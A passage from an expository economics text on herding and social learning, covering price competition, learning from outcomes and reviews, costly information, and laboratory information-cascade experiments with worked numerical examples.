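With evenly spread beliefs, too many buyers are close to the limit for A to give them up, so it charges $90 and sells to everyone. Purchases then provide no information about buyers' signals, and learning stops. With triangular beliefs, A would have to cut its price by a dollar or two for everyone to keep fewer than 1% of buyers, so it doesn't try to keep them. When both firms set their best prices, A charges about $92.60 and B about 76 cents, and B sells to 0.8% of buyers, which is enough for purchases to keep providing information about buyers' signals.

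The general argument weighs what A gains from a very small price increase against the buyers it loses. A gains the increase on almost every sale. If the density at the limit is zero, the share of buyers lost is proportional only to the square of the increase, so a small enough increase always raises A's profit, whatever the public belief. If the density is positive, the share lost is proportional to the increase itself, and whether an increase raises profit depends on how far ahead A is. As the public belief approaches certainty, buyers' overall beliefs move closer together, so the same increase loses A more buyers.

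With evenly spread beliefs, selling to every buyer becomes worthwhile for A only when the public odds in its favor reach about 30 to 1. At 3 to 1, where learning would end under fixed prices, A charges about $66 and B about $28. B then gets 24% of buyers if A is better and 47% if B is better, so later buyers can still learn a great deal from earlier purchases.

### The comparison with fixed prices

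When prices are fixed and equal, the arrival of nonconformists is enough to correct mistakes. When firms compete on price, they respond to nonconformists, and if there are enough of them, the leader will cut its price to keep them. Arieli and colleagues conclude that in this setting nonconformists help learning when they are scarce but stop it when they are plentiful.

The theorem might suggest that price competition rescues the better product in one case and ruins it in the other. The worked example gives a different impression. Here is the chance that the worse product ends up with the whole market, starting from even odds:

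| | Fixed, equal prices | Competing firms |
|---|---|---|
| Even spread | 25% | about 3% |
| Triangular | 25% | 0% |

Prices help the better product in both cases. With evenly spread beliefs, the public odds settle at about 30 to 1 instead of 3 to 1, because the trailing firm's discount keeps attracting doubters long after they would have joined the crowd at equal prices. Having many nonconformists still leaves a small risk of a permanent mistake.

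That risk also shrinks gradually. Arieli and colleagues prove that as the density at the limit approaches zero, the belief at which the leader shuts out its rival approaches certainty. If the density at the limit were a tenth of its value under the even spread, A would not try to keep every buyer until the odds passed about 318 to 1.

Signals with finitely many values can't have vanishing margins, since a fixed share of buyers always has the strongest one. In the binary model with signals that are right 70% of the time, a leader shuts out its rival once the odds in its favor reach about 9.5 to 1. Moscarini and Ottaviani first studied this case in a 1997 paper and found that the leader needs a stronger public belief to shut out its rival when signals are more accurate.

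More accurate signals don't always make a market better at learning, however. The evenly spread signals are more informative than the triangular ones, because adding noise to the evenly spread signals can produce the triangular ones. When prices are equal, the first buyer chooses wrongly 37.5% of the time with evenly spread signals and 41.7% of the time with triangular ones. Yet only the market with triangular signals is certain to find the better product.

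### What a sale means when prices differ

The overturning principle fails here. In the triangular example, the buyer who chooses B when the odds are 57 to 1 for A is still at least 95% sure that A is better. She buys B because it is almost $92 cheaper. Her purchase is about 2.6 times as likely if B is better, so it lowers the odds for A to about 22 to 1. Arieli and colleagues write that the market is "completely turned" when such a buyer arrives. With these signals, a single purchase can't turn the market at long odds, because no purchase can change the odds by more than a factor of three. Turning it takes several contrary purchases fairly close together.

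Learning is therefore slow. In the 2019 version, Arieli and colleagues conjectured that wrong herds would break up faster under price competition with vanishing margins. The triangular example is evidence against this, at least when compared with the unbounded example at fixed prices. After an unbroken run of *n* purchases of A, for large *n*, the odds for A are only about 16√*n*, or 1,600 to 1 after ten thousand purchases, compared with 20,001 to 1 in the unbounded example. The chance that a wrong run reaches *n* buyers falls like 1/*n*^(3/4), more slowly than the 1/*n* in the unbounded example.

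A herd in the strict sense never forms either. Even if A is better, B still makes an occasional sale because it is so cheap. But these sales become very rare, with roughly four between the thousandth buyer and the millionth, and A's share approaches 100%.

### Firms that look ahead

Firms that care about future revenue have a reason to avoid competing. They could take turns, with A charging a prohibitively high price to every second buyer and B doing the same to the others. Each buyer would then have only one reasonable offer, so later buyers would learn nothing from her purchase. If the firms are patient enough, this can be an equilibrium, and learning then stops even with vanishing margins.

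The published theorem rules out such schemes by requiring each firm's price to depend only on the current public belief, not on the date or on how its rival behaved in the past. It then gives two results for bounded signals:

- With vanishing margins, learning succeeds however patient the firms are, as long as they don't randomise their prices. If they may randomise, the proof also requires that some private beliefs lie below 1/3 and some above 2/3.
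- Without vanishing margins, learning fails in every equilibrium where firms don't randomise.

The 2019 version had claimed the first result for every equilibrium, which the turn-taking scheme contradicts.

If margins vanish, even a patient leader has no reason to shut out its rival. Suppose A raises its price slightly for one buyer and then returns to the price that wins everyone. It earns more from that buyer, as in the table above. Her choice also moves the public belief in A up or down, which changes the price A can charge afterwards. That price rises faster when the belief is stronger, so a rise in the belief adds more to the price than an equal fall takes away. On average, A is no worse off for letting the buyer reveal her signal.

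### What else the result needs

B must be willing to stay in the market while selling almost nothing. In the triangular example at 57 to 1, it earns about six-tenths of a cent for each buyer who arrives. B has no rent or salaries to pay in the model, so it can wait for the contrary purchases that would restore its reputation. A firm with even modest fixed costs would close before those purchases came, and buyers would learn nothing more from its sales.

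The firms must also know how buyers' signals are distributed, since otherwise the leader couldn't judge how many doubters it would lose by raising its price. They must not know which product is better. If they did, their prices could reveal this, and the outcome would depend on what buyers concluded from a price they hadn't expected. Arieli and colleagues report that Manuel Mueller-Frank studied firms that know which product is better and found equilibria in which buyers learn the truth but don't all choose the better product.

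Other assumptions matter less. The proofs still work, with small changes, if the worse product has some value. The authors also expect that allowing firms to pay people to take their products would make little difference in the long run.

### When a better innovation fails

The 2019 version applies the theorem to new technology. An established firm that buyers trust can price a better newcomer out of the market if there are enough nonconformists, or early adopters in marketing terms, to be worth keeping as customers. The authors conclude that policies to support entry may be justified in that case. If there are few early adopters, the established firm ignores them, and the newcomer can build a reputation through their purchases.

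They illustrate this with two cases from the 1990s. Barnes & Noble kept its usual discounts when Amazon began selling books online for less, and lost its lead. Sony cut the price of its PlayStation by 30% a month before Sega launched the Dreamcast, which Sega abandoned within two years. The authors suggest that few book buyers were ready to give up ordinary shops, whereas many console buyers had strong opinions of their own. But they had no measure of either group's private beliefs, and they advise readers to treat the cases with caution. The published article leaves out both cases.

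In the evenly spread example, a newcomer's prospects depend on buyers' starting belief. If buyers begin at 40 to 1 in favor of the established product, its maker shuts out the newcomer from the first sale onward, and even a better newcomer never sells anything. Only one newcomer in 41 would be better in such a market, so the overall chance of losing a superior product is still small. If prices were fixed and equal, a newcomer would be shut out at any starting odds above 3 to 1 against it.

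The 2019 version proposes a minimum price as a remedy, but it would be hard to design. At odds of 57 to 1, the leader shuts out its rival by charging $90 for a product buyers think is worth about $98, so a lower floor would change nothing. A floor above $90 that applied to both firms would drive out the newcomer, since no buyer would pay more than $5 for its product. The floor would have to apply only to the leader and rise with its reputation.

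### Prices that reveal everything

Purchases also stay informative if the price gap between A and B equals the expected difference in their quality. Avery and Zemsky showed in 1998 that learning continues in a financial market where a dealer always sets the price at the asset's expected value. With A and B, such a gap would offset everything buyers had learned from earlier purchases, so each would follow her own signal.

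*The welfare costs of informationally efficient prices* (Koren and Mueller-Frank, 2022) shows that the more often prices are set this way, the lower expected welfare becomes. The triangular example shows why. At odds of 57 to 1, the expected difference in quality is worth $96.55. If A cost that much more than B, 41.7% of buyers would choose B even if A were better. The public belief would soon be almost perfect, but each new buyer would still be as likely to choose wrongly as the first. With competing firms, the price gap is about $92, and fewer than 1% choose B. The leading firm wants sales as well as a high price, so it keeps the gap small enough that most buyers have a reason to follow the public belief.

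Which prices help buyers learn also depends on what buyers can observe. When they can see only purchases, a high price is informative because some buyers refuse it. *Dynamic Pricing With Recommendation and Consumer Feedback*, a 2026 article in the *RAND Journal of Economics*, considers a single seller who receives feedback from people who have used the product, and receives it faster when sales are higher. The seller's best strategy includes periods of suddenly cutting the price and recommending the product more warmly than the evidence warrants. A low price that wins every buyer would end learning in the models of Bose and colleagues, but in this model it produces more feedback.

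## What happens when buyers read reviews or must pay for information?

Most buyers can learn how well products worked for other people, as well as which ones they bought. A neighbour may mention that her vacuum cleaner broke within a month, and shopping websites collect thousands of such reports. A wrong herd could not last if these reports made the quality of both products known, but people can only report on products they have tried, so buyers in a herd on A learn nothing new about B.

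### Nobody wants to go first

Cao, Han and Hirshleifer (2011), in *Taking the road less traveled by*, found that people can keep making poor choices even when everyone sees how earlier choices turned out. Bikhchandani and colleagues give an example from this work in their survey. Product A is worth 1 or −1 to everyone, and product B is worth 2 or −2. The four combinations are equally likely. Each buyer takes one product, and a single purchase reveals that product's value to everyone.

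Suppose each buyer also has a private signal about B that is right 70% of the time, and nobody has one about A. If the first buyer's signal favours B, she tries it and everyone learns its value. If not, she takes A. If A then turns out to be worth 1, a second buyer whose signal favours B still thinks B is only 50% likely to be good, because her signal and the first buyer's cancel. B is worth 0 to her on average, so she takes A, and so does everyone after her.

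| Value of A | Value of B | Better product | Chance that buyers settle on the worse one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | B | 30% |
| −1 | 2 | B | 2.7% |
| 1 | −2 | A | 0% |
| −1 | −2 | A | 0% |

Buyers therefore make most of their lasting mistakes when A is good enough to stay with. If they couldn't see how purchases turned out, they would be in the ordinary binary model and would settle on the worse product 25% of the time in every row. Seeing results helps a great deal in three of the four cases, but when both products are good it makes buyers give up on B sooner. *Taking the Road Less Traveled* (Cao and Hirshleifer, 2002), an earlier working paper, gives numerical examples in which news of results leaves people worse off on average, so delaying the news would help them.

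The information externality now applies to experiments as well as to signals. If the second buyer tried B anyway, she would give up 1 on average. Each later buyer would have a 50% chance of gaining 1 from what she discovered, so three later buyers would be enough to make the experiment worthwhile for the group, but the second buyer would receive none of that gain.

Unbounded signals about B would solve the problem in this example. If B were good, someone would eventually receive a signal strong enough to justify trying it, and one trial would reveal its quality. Trials are less conclusive when the same product works well for some buyers and badly for others. Cao and Hirshleifer show that with such variation, a wrong cascade can start even after buyers have tried both products many times. A run of bad experiences may break the cascade, but there is some chance that it lasts forever, in which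 case buyers learn exactly how good the popular product is but never learn how good the other is.

### Seeing results but not choices

The buyers above know which product produced each result, but often people see only the result. A farmer can see how well a neighbour's crop did without knowing how he planted it, and a parent may hear that a child was ill but not whether she was vaccinated. *Sequential Social Learning from Outcomes* (Danenberg and Wolitzky, 2026) studies people who have private signals and see the results, but not the choices, of everyone before them. The model has two states, two choices and two possible results, and anyone who knew a person's choice could always learn something about the state from its result.

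Learning can then fail in two situations:

- *Match confounding*: each choice is more likely to succeed when it is the right one for the state. A good harvest suggests that the neighbour chose the right technique, but not which technique that was.
- *Oppositional confounding*: the state and the choice push the result in opposite directions, and the choice has the larger effect. A dangerous disease makes more children ill, but it also leads more parents to vaccinate.

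In the vaccination case, a disease is either highly infectious, so that parents should vaccinate, or less infectious, so that they should not. One set of numbers in the paper fits this story, with the following chances that a child falls ill:

| | Highly infectious | Less infectious |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccinated | 20% | 10% |
| Not vaccinated | 90% | 80% |

Suppose private beliefs are evenly spread between 25% and 75%, as in the bounded example. If the public belief that the disease is highly infectious is 50%, then 62.5% of parents vaccinate when it is highly infectious and 37.5% when it isn't. About 46% of children fall ill in the first case and 54% in the second, so an ill child is evidence that the disease is *less* infectious. If parents are nearly certain that the disease is highly infectious, they all vaccinate. The illness rate is then 20% if they are right and 10% if they are wrong,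 so an ill child is evidence that the disease is more infectious.

At some public belief in between, seeing whether children fall ill must give parents no information. This happens when the vaccination rates in the two cases differ by exactly one-seventh. At a public belief of 66%, about 90% of parents vaccinate if the disease is highly infectious and 76% if it isn't, and 27% of children fall ill either way. There is a second such point at 34%. If the public belief starts at 50%, it can't cross either point, because its steps shrink as it gets closer. It settles at one of them, and parents never learn whether the disease is highly infectious.

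More accurate signals don't prevent this, and less accurate ones do:

| Private beliefs evenly spread between | Right choice with own signal only | Long run, seeing only choices | Long run, seeing only results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% and 60% | 55% | 60% | 100% |
| 25% and 75% | 62.5% | 75% | 68% |
| 0% and 100% | 75% | 100% | 93% |

Stronger signals help when people see others' choices, because they can break a wrong herd, but when people see only results, stronger signals make it harder to infer what others chose. Parents with very weak signals nearly all follow the public belief, so everyone knows roughly how many vaccinated and can judge the disease from the number of ill children. Even a cascade helps them, because it removes all doubt about what people chose. In this example, which starts from even odds, learning succeeds as long as private beliefs stay between about 36% and 64%. Just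 past that range, long-run accuracy can drop from 100% to 57%, then rise again as parents' own signals improve.

Match confounding works a little differently. Suppose a farmer's crop succeeds with probability 3/4 if he picks the right technique and 1/4 if he picks the wrong one. At a public belief of 50%, success is equally likely in both states, however strong or weak signals are. Learning therefore depends on whether the public belief stays near 50%. If it rises to 52% in favour of the true state and private beliefs run from 40% to 60%, many farmers change technique and the chance of success is 57%, compared with 47% if the other state were true, so harvests quickly become informative. With the unbounded signals in the last row of the table, the two chances are 63% and 61%, and the public belief can drift back to 50% and stay there.

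Danenberg and Wolitzky prove, under mild technical conditions, that in both situations learning succeeds from almost every starting belief if signals are noisy enough, and fails from a range of starting beliefs if signals are accurate enough. Beliefs can get stuck even though signals are unbounded, as they can when buyers' tastes differ, but here everyone has the same tastes.

The result depends on how much people see. If people can distinguish more than two outcomes, such as no illness, a mild case and a severe one, a single public belief would make each outcome equally likely in both states only by coincidence. The order of events also matters. In a 2018 model by Wolitzky, large groups act at once and people see an unordered sample of earlier outcomes. In a case much like vaccination, accurate signals help learning in this model, while noisy ones prevent it.

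### Reviews by people who chose the product

A customer review links the result to the product, which removes the confounding above. Reviewers also report their own experience, so a review doesn't pass on the crowd's opinion as a purchase can. But reviewers chose to buy the product, and people are more likely to buy what they expect to like.

Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from Reviews*, call this the selection effect. Their model has one product, of high or low quality, and customers who decide in turn whether to buy it. Each customer knows part of her own taste in advance and discovers the rest by using the product. In one of their examples, the product is free and high quality adds 1 to its value. The part of taste that customers know is spread evenly from −1 to 1, and the part they discover later from −2 to 2. A buyer clicks "like" if her total value is at least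 zero. The share of reviews that are likes then depends on the product's reputation as well as its quality:

| | Customers think quality is high | Customers think quality is low |
|---|---|---|
| Quality is high | 75% | 87.5% |
| Quality is low | 50% | 62.5% |

A bad reputation improves reviews, because only customers who already like that kind of product still buy it.

Customers who can see the full history of reviews can allow for this, since they know the product's reputation when each review appeared. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that these customers learn the product's quality, whatever they believed at first, if the keenest possible customer would buy the product even knowing its quality was low. Otherwise, a few bad reviews can end sales of a good product, so the reviews that would have corrected the mistake never appear. This condition ensures learning, as unbounded signals do when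 people see only purchases, and a lower price makes it easier to meet.

When the condition holds by some margin, buyers learn much faster than they would from purchases alone. The remaining doubt shrinks by a roughly constant proportion with each customer, as it would if buyers could see each other's private signals. In the example, 18 reviews of a high-quality product cut the doubt to a tenth on average, and 11 reviews do the same for a low-quality one.

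Most shoppers see only a summary. If a site reports just the share of likes, a reader must work out what share a product of each quality would have by now. A high-quality product with a good reputation would have about 75% likes, while a low-quality one with a bad reputation would have about 62.5%, instead of the 50% it would get from a broader group of buyers. Because 75% is harder to tell from 62.5% than from 50%, cutting the doubt to a tenth takes about 65 reviews for a high-quality product and 60 for a low-quality one. If the possible shares for the two kinds of product overlapped, readers might never learn which kind they were looking at.

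Acemoglu and colleagues show that people learn faster from a summary of reviews than from the full history when a better reputation makes favourable reviews more common. Finer rating scales also help, as long as the new options don't change how people use the old ones.

All of this assumes that readers correct for selection. Besbes and Scarsini found that customers who take the average review at face value generally end up overestimating quality. The practical effect may still be small when there are many reviews. Hui, Klein and Stahl (2024), in *Learning from Online Ratings*, fitted a model to eBay data and found that 25 transactions were enough to identify a seller's type correctly more than 95% of the time, even though the ratings were biased.

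Faster learning from reviews always makes customers better off when there is only one product, but it may not when several compete. *Balanced Social Learning* (2026) shows that nearly efficient outcomes then require people to learn from reviews slowly, and in a particular way. If each review changes opinion only slightly, differences in taste keep some customers buying each product, so no good product drops out before its quality is known. If a few reviews can change opinion a lot, buyers may abandon a good product after some bad luck, much as they never try B in the four-state example.

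### When signals cost money

Testing a product or reading about it takes time, and a buyer who can copy others may not bother. In the binary model, suppose the better product is worth $100 more than the worse one and a signal is right 70% of the time. A signal is then worth $20 to the first buyer. It is worth nothing to the second buyer, because even a signal that contradicted the first buyer's purchase would only leave her indifferent between the products. Bikhchandani and colleagues point out that if signals cost anything, nobody after the first buyer gets one. The whole market then follows a single signal and settles on the worse product 30% of the time, compared with 25% when signals are free.

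Unbounded signals don't prevent this. In the unbounded example, private beliefs are evenly spread between 0 and 1. If the public probability that the leading product is worse is *d*, getting a signal cuts a buyer's chance of a mistake by *d*², from *d* to *d*(1 − *d*). With $100 at stake, the signal is worth $100 × *d*². If it costs 50 cents, buyers stop getting signals once *d* is below about 7%. If the first seven buyers all choose A, the odds that A is better reach 15 to 1, and everyone after them buys A without getting a signal.

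The worse product prevails in 6% to 7% of markets, whereas it never would if signals were free. Even when a signal costs only one cent, the worse product has about a 1% chance of prevailing. Some signals would be strong enough to overturn the herd, but no buyer pays to find out whether she would get one.

Ali (2018) shows in *Herding with costly information* that, for any kind of signal, a buyer can't gain more from information than the probability that she is about to make a mistake times what the mistake would cost her. If every test costs at least 50 cents and a mistake would cost $100, nobody will pay even for a perfect test once the public belief in one product is above 99.5%.

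A perfect test with a fixed price does no harm if the first buyer takes it, since everyone can then safely copy her. A good but fallible test is dangerous because each buyer would need to add her own result to the others', but buyers stop doing so while the crowd may still be wrong.

Paying for conversation has the same effect. Cao and Hirshleifer consider people who can pay a fee to learn everything their immediate predecessor knows, including what she learned from people before her. However small the fee, someone eventually decides that copying the predecessor is good enough. After that, what earlier people knew no longer reaches later ones.

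### Who must be able to learn cheaply

Costs do not prevent learning if some buyers can get very strong evidence at almost no cost. With two products, Ali shows that learning is complete if, for every budget above zero, some fraction of buyers can get information within that budget that could overturn the public belief, however strong that belief is and whichever product it favours. A low average cost is not enough, because some buyers' costs must come arbitrarily close to zero. No single test has to offer arbitrarily strong evidence, provided that buyers can choose from a series of tests that come ever closer to certainty.

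Suppose, in the unbounded example, that the cost of a signal varies from buyer to buyer and is equally likely to be any amount from $0 to $10. When buyers have a 1% doubt, a signal is worth one cent, so only one buyer in a thousand gets one. That is enough to keep purchases informative, and the market eventually settles on the better product, but buyers take far longer to become confident. A million purchases of A in a row raise the odds for A to only about 390 to 1, compared with two million to 1 if signals are free.

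Other models lead to similar conditions. In Burguet and Vives's model, people choose how accurate a signal to buy and then guess a number. They learn the truth only if the first small amount of accuracy costs almost nothing. Mueller-Frank and Pai let people pay to discover exactly what an option is worth, and learning again requires that some of them can do so almost for free. Hendricks, Sorensen and Wiseman study a related search model in which consumers see only the share of earlier consumers who purchased.

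Weaker evidence is enough when any change in belief changes what a person does, as when she guesses a probability. Ali shows that even a mildly informative signal is then sufficient, provided that some people can get it at a cost arbitrarily close to zero. A choice between two vacuum cleaners is different because a small change in belief may not change which one a person buys. Enthusiasts who enjoy comparing motors might meet the cost condition, but their tests would also need to be capable of showing that a very popular machine is worse.

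Charging buyers to see other people's purchases can make the better product more likely to prevail. Bikhchandani and colleagues note that early buyers may then rely on their own signals until the record is informative enough to be worth the price. Suppose that seeing the record costs $10 in the binary model with free signals that are right 70% of the time. Looking is worth at most $8.40 to any of the first four buyers, so they don't look, and their purchases reveal their signals. It is worth $13.70 to the fifth buyer, who pays, as does everyone after her. The better product prevails 85% of the time, compared with 75% when looking is free, but later buyers are no better off because the fee uses up the whole gain.

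## Do people in laboratory experiments herd as the theory says?

Experimenters hand out the private signals, so they can tell when a participant copies the crowd despite having a signal that points the other way. Sales records don't contain this information. Most of the experiments use the binary model, with two urns in place of the two products.

Later experiments followed the design that Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt used in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory* (1997). Urn A holds two balls of one kind and one of another, and urn B holds the reverse. The experimenters pick an urn at random. Six subjects each privately see one ball drawn from it, then guess the urn in turn, after hearing all the earlier guesses. They earn money for guessing correctly. Each ball therefore points to the correct urn two times in three. If subjects who find both urns equally likely follow their own signals,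 a lead of two guesses for one urn starts a cascade, and in theory one cascade in five is on the wrong urn.

Subjects usually joined the cascades. In *Self-Correcting Information Cascades*, Goeree, Palfrey and colleagues (2007) compared their own results with 45 of these sequences. A cascade formed and lasted to the sixth guess in 64% of them, and formed but broke in another 27%. Subjects guessed against a cascade more than a quarter of the time when their signals contradicted it, and nearly 5% of the time when their signals agreed with it.

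### Longer sequences

Six guesses are too few to show whether a cascade lasts. At Caltech and UCLA, Goeree and colleagues ran sequences of 20 and 40 subjects, with signals that were right either five or six times in nine. A correct guess earned a dollar and a wrong one ten cents. Their 2004 working paper covers 322 sequences and 8,760 decisions:

| Signals right | Subjects in sequence | Sequences | First cascade lasted to the end | Average number of cascades | Average length |
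|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5/9 | 20 | 116 | 5 | 3.5 | 2.4 |
| 5/9 | 40 | 56 | 0 | 7.5 | 2.0 |
| 6/9 | 20 | 90 | 12 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| 6/9 | 40 | 60 | 8 | 3.7 | 7.8 |

In theory, every sequence would have had a single cascade that never broke, but only 25 of the 322 did. In the rest, cascades repeatedly formed and collapsed.

After a cascade broke, the next one was usually on the same urn. But wrong cascades were followed by correct ones more than 21% of the time, while correct cascades were followed by wrong ones less than 6% of the time. Later cascades were therefore right more often than earlier ones.

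How closely people follow the theory depends heavily on how accurate their signals are. In one extra session, where signals were right three times in four, the first cascade lasted through all 20 guesses in 28 of 30 sequences. That is close to what the theory predicts, though it is only one session.

### Why errors can do the work of nonconformists

Goeree and colleagues explain the cycles with a model called quantal response equilibrium. People make mistakes, expensive mistakes are rarer than cheap ones, and everyone allows for this when interpreting other people's choices. If a subject thinks that A is correct with probability π, then

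*chance that she chooses A = 1 / (1 + e^(λ(1 − 2π)))*

When λ is zero she chooses at random, and as λ grows she comes closer to always making the better choice. The simplest version of the model fits the pooled data best with λ at about 6.1. With signals that are right two times in three, this gives:

| Public odds for A | Chance of choosing B with a signal for A | Chance of choosing B with a signal for B | Public odds after a choice of B |
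|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.8% | 11.5% | 2.2 |
| 20 | 0.3% | 0.7% | 15.5 |
| 99 | 0.23% | 0.28% | 93 |

At odds of 4 to 1 in favour of A, a fully rational subject chooses A whatever her signal. In this model she sometimes chooses B by mistake, and does so far more often when her signal favours B, because the mistake then reduces her expected payoff by less. A choice of B is therefore evidence for B. Consistent with this, 84% of the subjects who broke a cascade had a signal against it.

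In this model, people's mistakes depend on their signals, so every choice carries some information. Goeree and colleagues prove that the public belief converges to the truth even though signals are bounded. Buyers who choose at random, regardless of their signals, can't correct a wrong herd when signals are bounded. The mathematics is much the same as when tastes differ, since the model treats an error as a random extra liking for one of the urns. Convergence can become very slow, as the last row of the table shows, because when the public belief is near certainty, almost every contrary choice is purely a mistake and barely changes the odds.

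Errors alone don't fully explain how subjects behaved. Subjects who should have been indifferent followed their own signals 85% of the time rather than 50%. The model fits much better if subjects count their own signal as about two and a half signals, so that they treat odds of 2 to 1 as roughly 5.5 to 1. Allowing for subjects misjudging how often others make errors improves the fit far less.

### Telling a herd from a cascade

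To tell herds from cascades, Çelen and Kariv asked subjects in a 2004 experiment to state a cutoff rather than just make a choice. Each of the eight subjects had a private number, equally likely to be anything from −10 to 10, and A was the right choice if the eight numbers added up to more than zero. Before seeing her number, each subject heard the earlier choices and stated her cutoff. She got A if her number was above it.

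If everyone so far has chosen A, the rational cutoffs are 0, −5, −7.5, −8.75 and so on, down to −9.92 for the eighth subject. They never reach −10, so in theory herds form but cascades don't. A subject who states a cutoff of −10 is in a cascade, because she will choose A whatever signal she draws. A subject who states −5 and then draws a 3 also agrees with the crowd, but she isn't in a cascade, because a signal below −5 would have led her to choose B.

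Subjects in this experiment behaved roughly like Bayesians who allow for other people's errors. But in *An Experimental Test of Observational Learning Under Imperfect Information*, Çelen and Kariv (2005) found that subjects imitated much less, and less than they rationally should have, when they could see only the choice of the person just before them. In a later version with Andrew Schotter, subjects were more willing to follow their predecessor's advice than to copy her choice, though the two were equally informative in equilibrium.

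### Do better-informed people break herds?

All of these subjects had signals of the same quality. The case for strong signals depends on better-informed people acting on what they know, and Koessler, Ziegelmeyer and colleagues (2008) tested whether they do in *Fragility of Information Cascades*. The 96 subjects were students in Strasbourg. In each session, nine had weak signals, right two times in three, and guessed in turn. Another seven had strong signals, right four times in five, and saw the first group's guesses. Urn A had a 55% chance of being the correct one at the start, which removes ties.

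In theory, a cascade among the first group never favors an urn by more than about 3.3 to 1, while a strong signal favors one by 4 to 1. Subjects with strong signals should therefore always have followed their signals. In 107 cases a strong signal contradicted a cascade, and subjects followed their signal in only about a third of them. They followed it in 60% of cases when the leading urn was two or three guesses ahead, and in about 16% when it was further ahead.

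This is less serious than it looks. Subjects with weak signals joined runs less readily than the theory predicts, so their guesses kept adding information. At the rates Koessler and colleagues recorded, four identical guesses put the odds that they were right at between 4 and 5 to 1, including the starting odds and assuming that subjects whose signals agreed with the run always joined it. A strong signal was about as informative as the run, so subjects who followed the run instead reduced their chance of being right only slightly.

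In *Excessive Herding in the Laboratory*, March and Ziegelmeyer (2018) used strong signals that were right 86% of the time, or odds of 6 to 1. They estimated that even long runs of public guesses carried no more information than two ordinary signals. Following a strong signal was always the better choice. Yet once a run was at least four guesses ahead, the average subject whose strong signal contradicted the run still followed it. These subjects would have earned more if they had not seen anyone else's guesses.

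Subjects whose signals were right only 57% of the time made the opposite mistake. They followed a single contrary guess only slightly more often than their own signal, though the incentive to follow the guess was 1.75 times as strong.

Three further experiments separated the possible causes. March and Ziegelmeyer classed subjects as conformists if they herded too much and as dissenters if they relied too much on their own signals:

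| What subjects saw | Conformists | Dissenters |
|---|---|---|
| Other people's signals | 14% | 32% |
| Guesses by computers known to be rational | 44% | 16% |
| Guesses by other subjects | 34% | 49% |

Conformity rose sharply when subjects had to work out the signals behind the guesses. This suggests that many treated each guess as if it were a signal. Dissent was highest when the guesses came from people, whom subjects wrongly expected to respond only weakly to their own signals.

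### Forgetting that earlier buyers copied

Koessler and colleagues found direct evidence of this way of counting when they paid subjects to state their beliefs. In theory, the public belief should stay the same during a cascade, but it rose with every further guess, almost exactly as it would if everyone had followed their own signal. The stated beliefs also matched subjects' own guesses 97% of the time, so a failure to act on their beliefs does not explain the excessive herding.

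Eyster and Rabin (2013), in *Extensive Imitation is Irrational and Harmful*, study what happens when people neglect this redundancy. Suppose buyers state how confident they are, and each treats every earlier statement as independent evidence. The first buyer's signal then counts once in the second buyer's statement, twice in the third's and 256 times in the tenth's. If signals are right 70% of the time, and the first two favour A and the next four favour B, the sixth buyer favours A at odds of about 770,000 to 1, even though the six signals together favour B by 5.4 to 1.

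Buyers who count like this can herd on the worse product even when signals are unbounded. In the unbounded example, ten purchases of A in a row raise the odds that A is better to 21 to 1 if buyers are rational. Naive buyers treat every purchase as tripling the odds, as the first does, and reach about 59,000 to 1. Signals strong enough to break the run then become rare so quickly that their probabilities, added up over all later buyers, have a finite total, and the run may never end. If B is better, everyone buys A forever about 10% of the time, which never happens with rational buyers.

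In a 2015 experiment by Eyster, Rabin and Weizsäcker, which March and Ziegelmeyer summarise, subjects saw the choices a whole group had made in the previous period. Rational subjects would sometimes have moved away from a popular choice to avoid counting the same early signals several times, but the actual subjects imitated too much.

### How much weight do people give their own signals?

In many experiments, subjects follow others less than the theory predicts. *Do We Follow Others When We Should?* (Weizsäcker 2010) pooled data from 13 of them. When following others would have paid better, subjects did so less than half the time. The average subject went against her own signal only when the odds that it was wrong exceeded 2 to 1, although any odds above even would have justified doing so.

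Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012) dispute the size of this bias in a comment with the same title. Weizsäcker had estimated the value of each choice partly from how often signals happened to be right in the sample, although subjects knew the true accuracy. Simulated players with correct beliefs, who made only random errors, would have seemed biased by this measure. With the true accuracy and a slightly different collection of 30,683 decisions by 2,948 subjects, the results were as follows:

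| | Weizsäcker | Ziegelmeyer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that her signal is wrong at which the average subject abandons it | 68% | 61% |
| Correct choices when following others pays better | 44% | 60% |

The bias persists, but it costs subjects little. In these situations they earned 87% of what the best choices would have earned, compared with 93% when their own signals were the better guide. A subject who follows her own signal when the odds are nearly even loses little, and her choice gives later subjects useful information.

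Some people may follow their own signals partly to help those who choose after them. In a study of altruism, March and Ziegelmeyer compared subjects whose choices others could see with subjects whose choices stayed private. When the incentive to herd was moderately weak, subjects whose choices were visible went against their own signals significantly less often.

Overweighting one's own signal and neglecting other people's copying have opposite effects on a herd, and an experiment by Angrisani, Guarino, Jehiel and Kitagawa (2021) compared them. Subjects stated in turn what they thought a good was worth, after seeing a private signal and all the earlier statements. The results were consistent with subjects overweighting their own signals, but not with their neglecting others' copying. This is hard to reconcile with the excessive herding of subjects who had strong signals, unless what people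 neglect depends on whether they see others' detailed statements or only their choices.

People also differ in how heavily they weigh their own signals. *Behavioral Social Learning* (March and Ziegelmeyer, 2009) gives an example in which half the people weigh their signals correctly, a sixth ignore them, and a third count them two or three times. After two identical choices, that last third still follow their own signals, so choices remain informative. If there is no limit to how heavily some people weigh their signals, the market behaves like one with unbounded private beliefs, because there can always be a buyer who weighs her signal heavily enough to go against the crowd. But her signal is no better than anyone else's, so a later buyer who understands this learns at most one ordinary signal from her choice. Her choice alone therefore can't reverse a long run of identical choices, as the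 choice of a buyer with a truly strong signal could.

Two studies tested imitation in other settings. In *Behavioral and Structural Barriers to Information Aggregation in Networks* (Agranov, Gillen and Persitz, 2026), subjects guessed repeatedly while watching their neighbours in a network, and they copied better-informed neighbours less than they should have. In *Learning Through Imitation* (Agranov, Lopez-Moctezuma and colleagues, 2026), subjects saw public data that contained all the relevant information. Subjects who could also see what others had chosen made the best choice more often, though the others' choices added no information. Copying presumably spared them some of the work of analysing the data.

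### What these experiments can show about unbounded signals

The urn experiments all use bounded signals, with likelihood ratios of 2 to 1 in most cases and 6 to 1 at the strongest. Çelen and Kariv's signals vary continuously, but within fixed limits. None of these experiments directly tests the theorem about unbounded signals.

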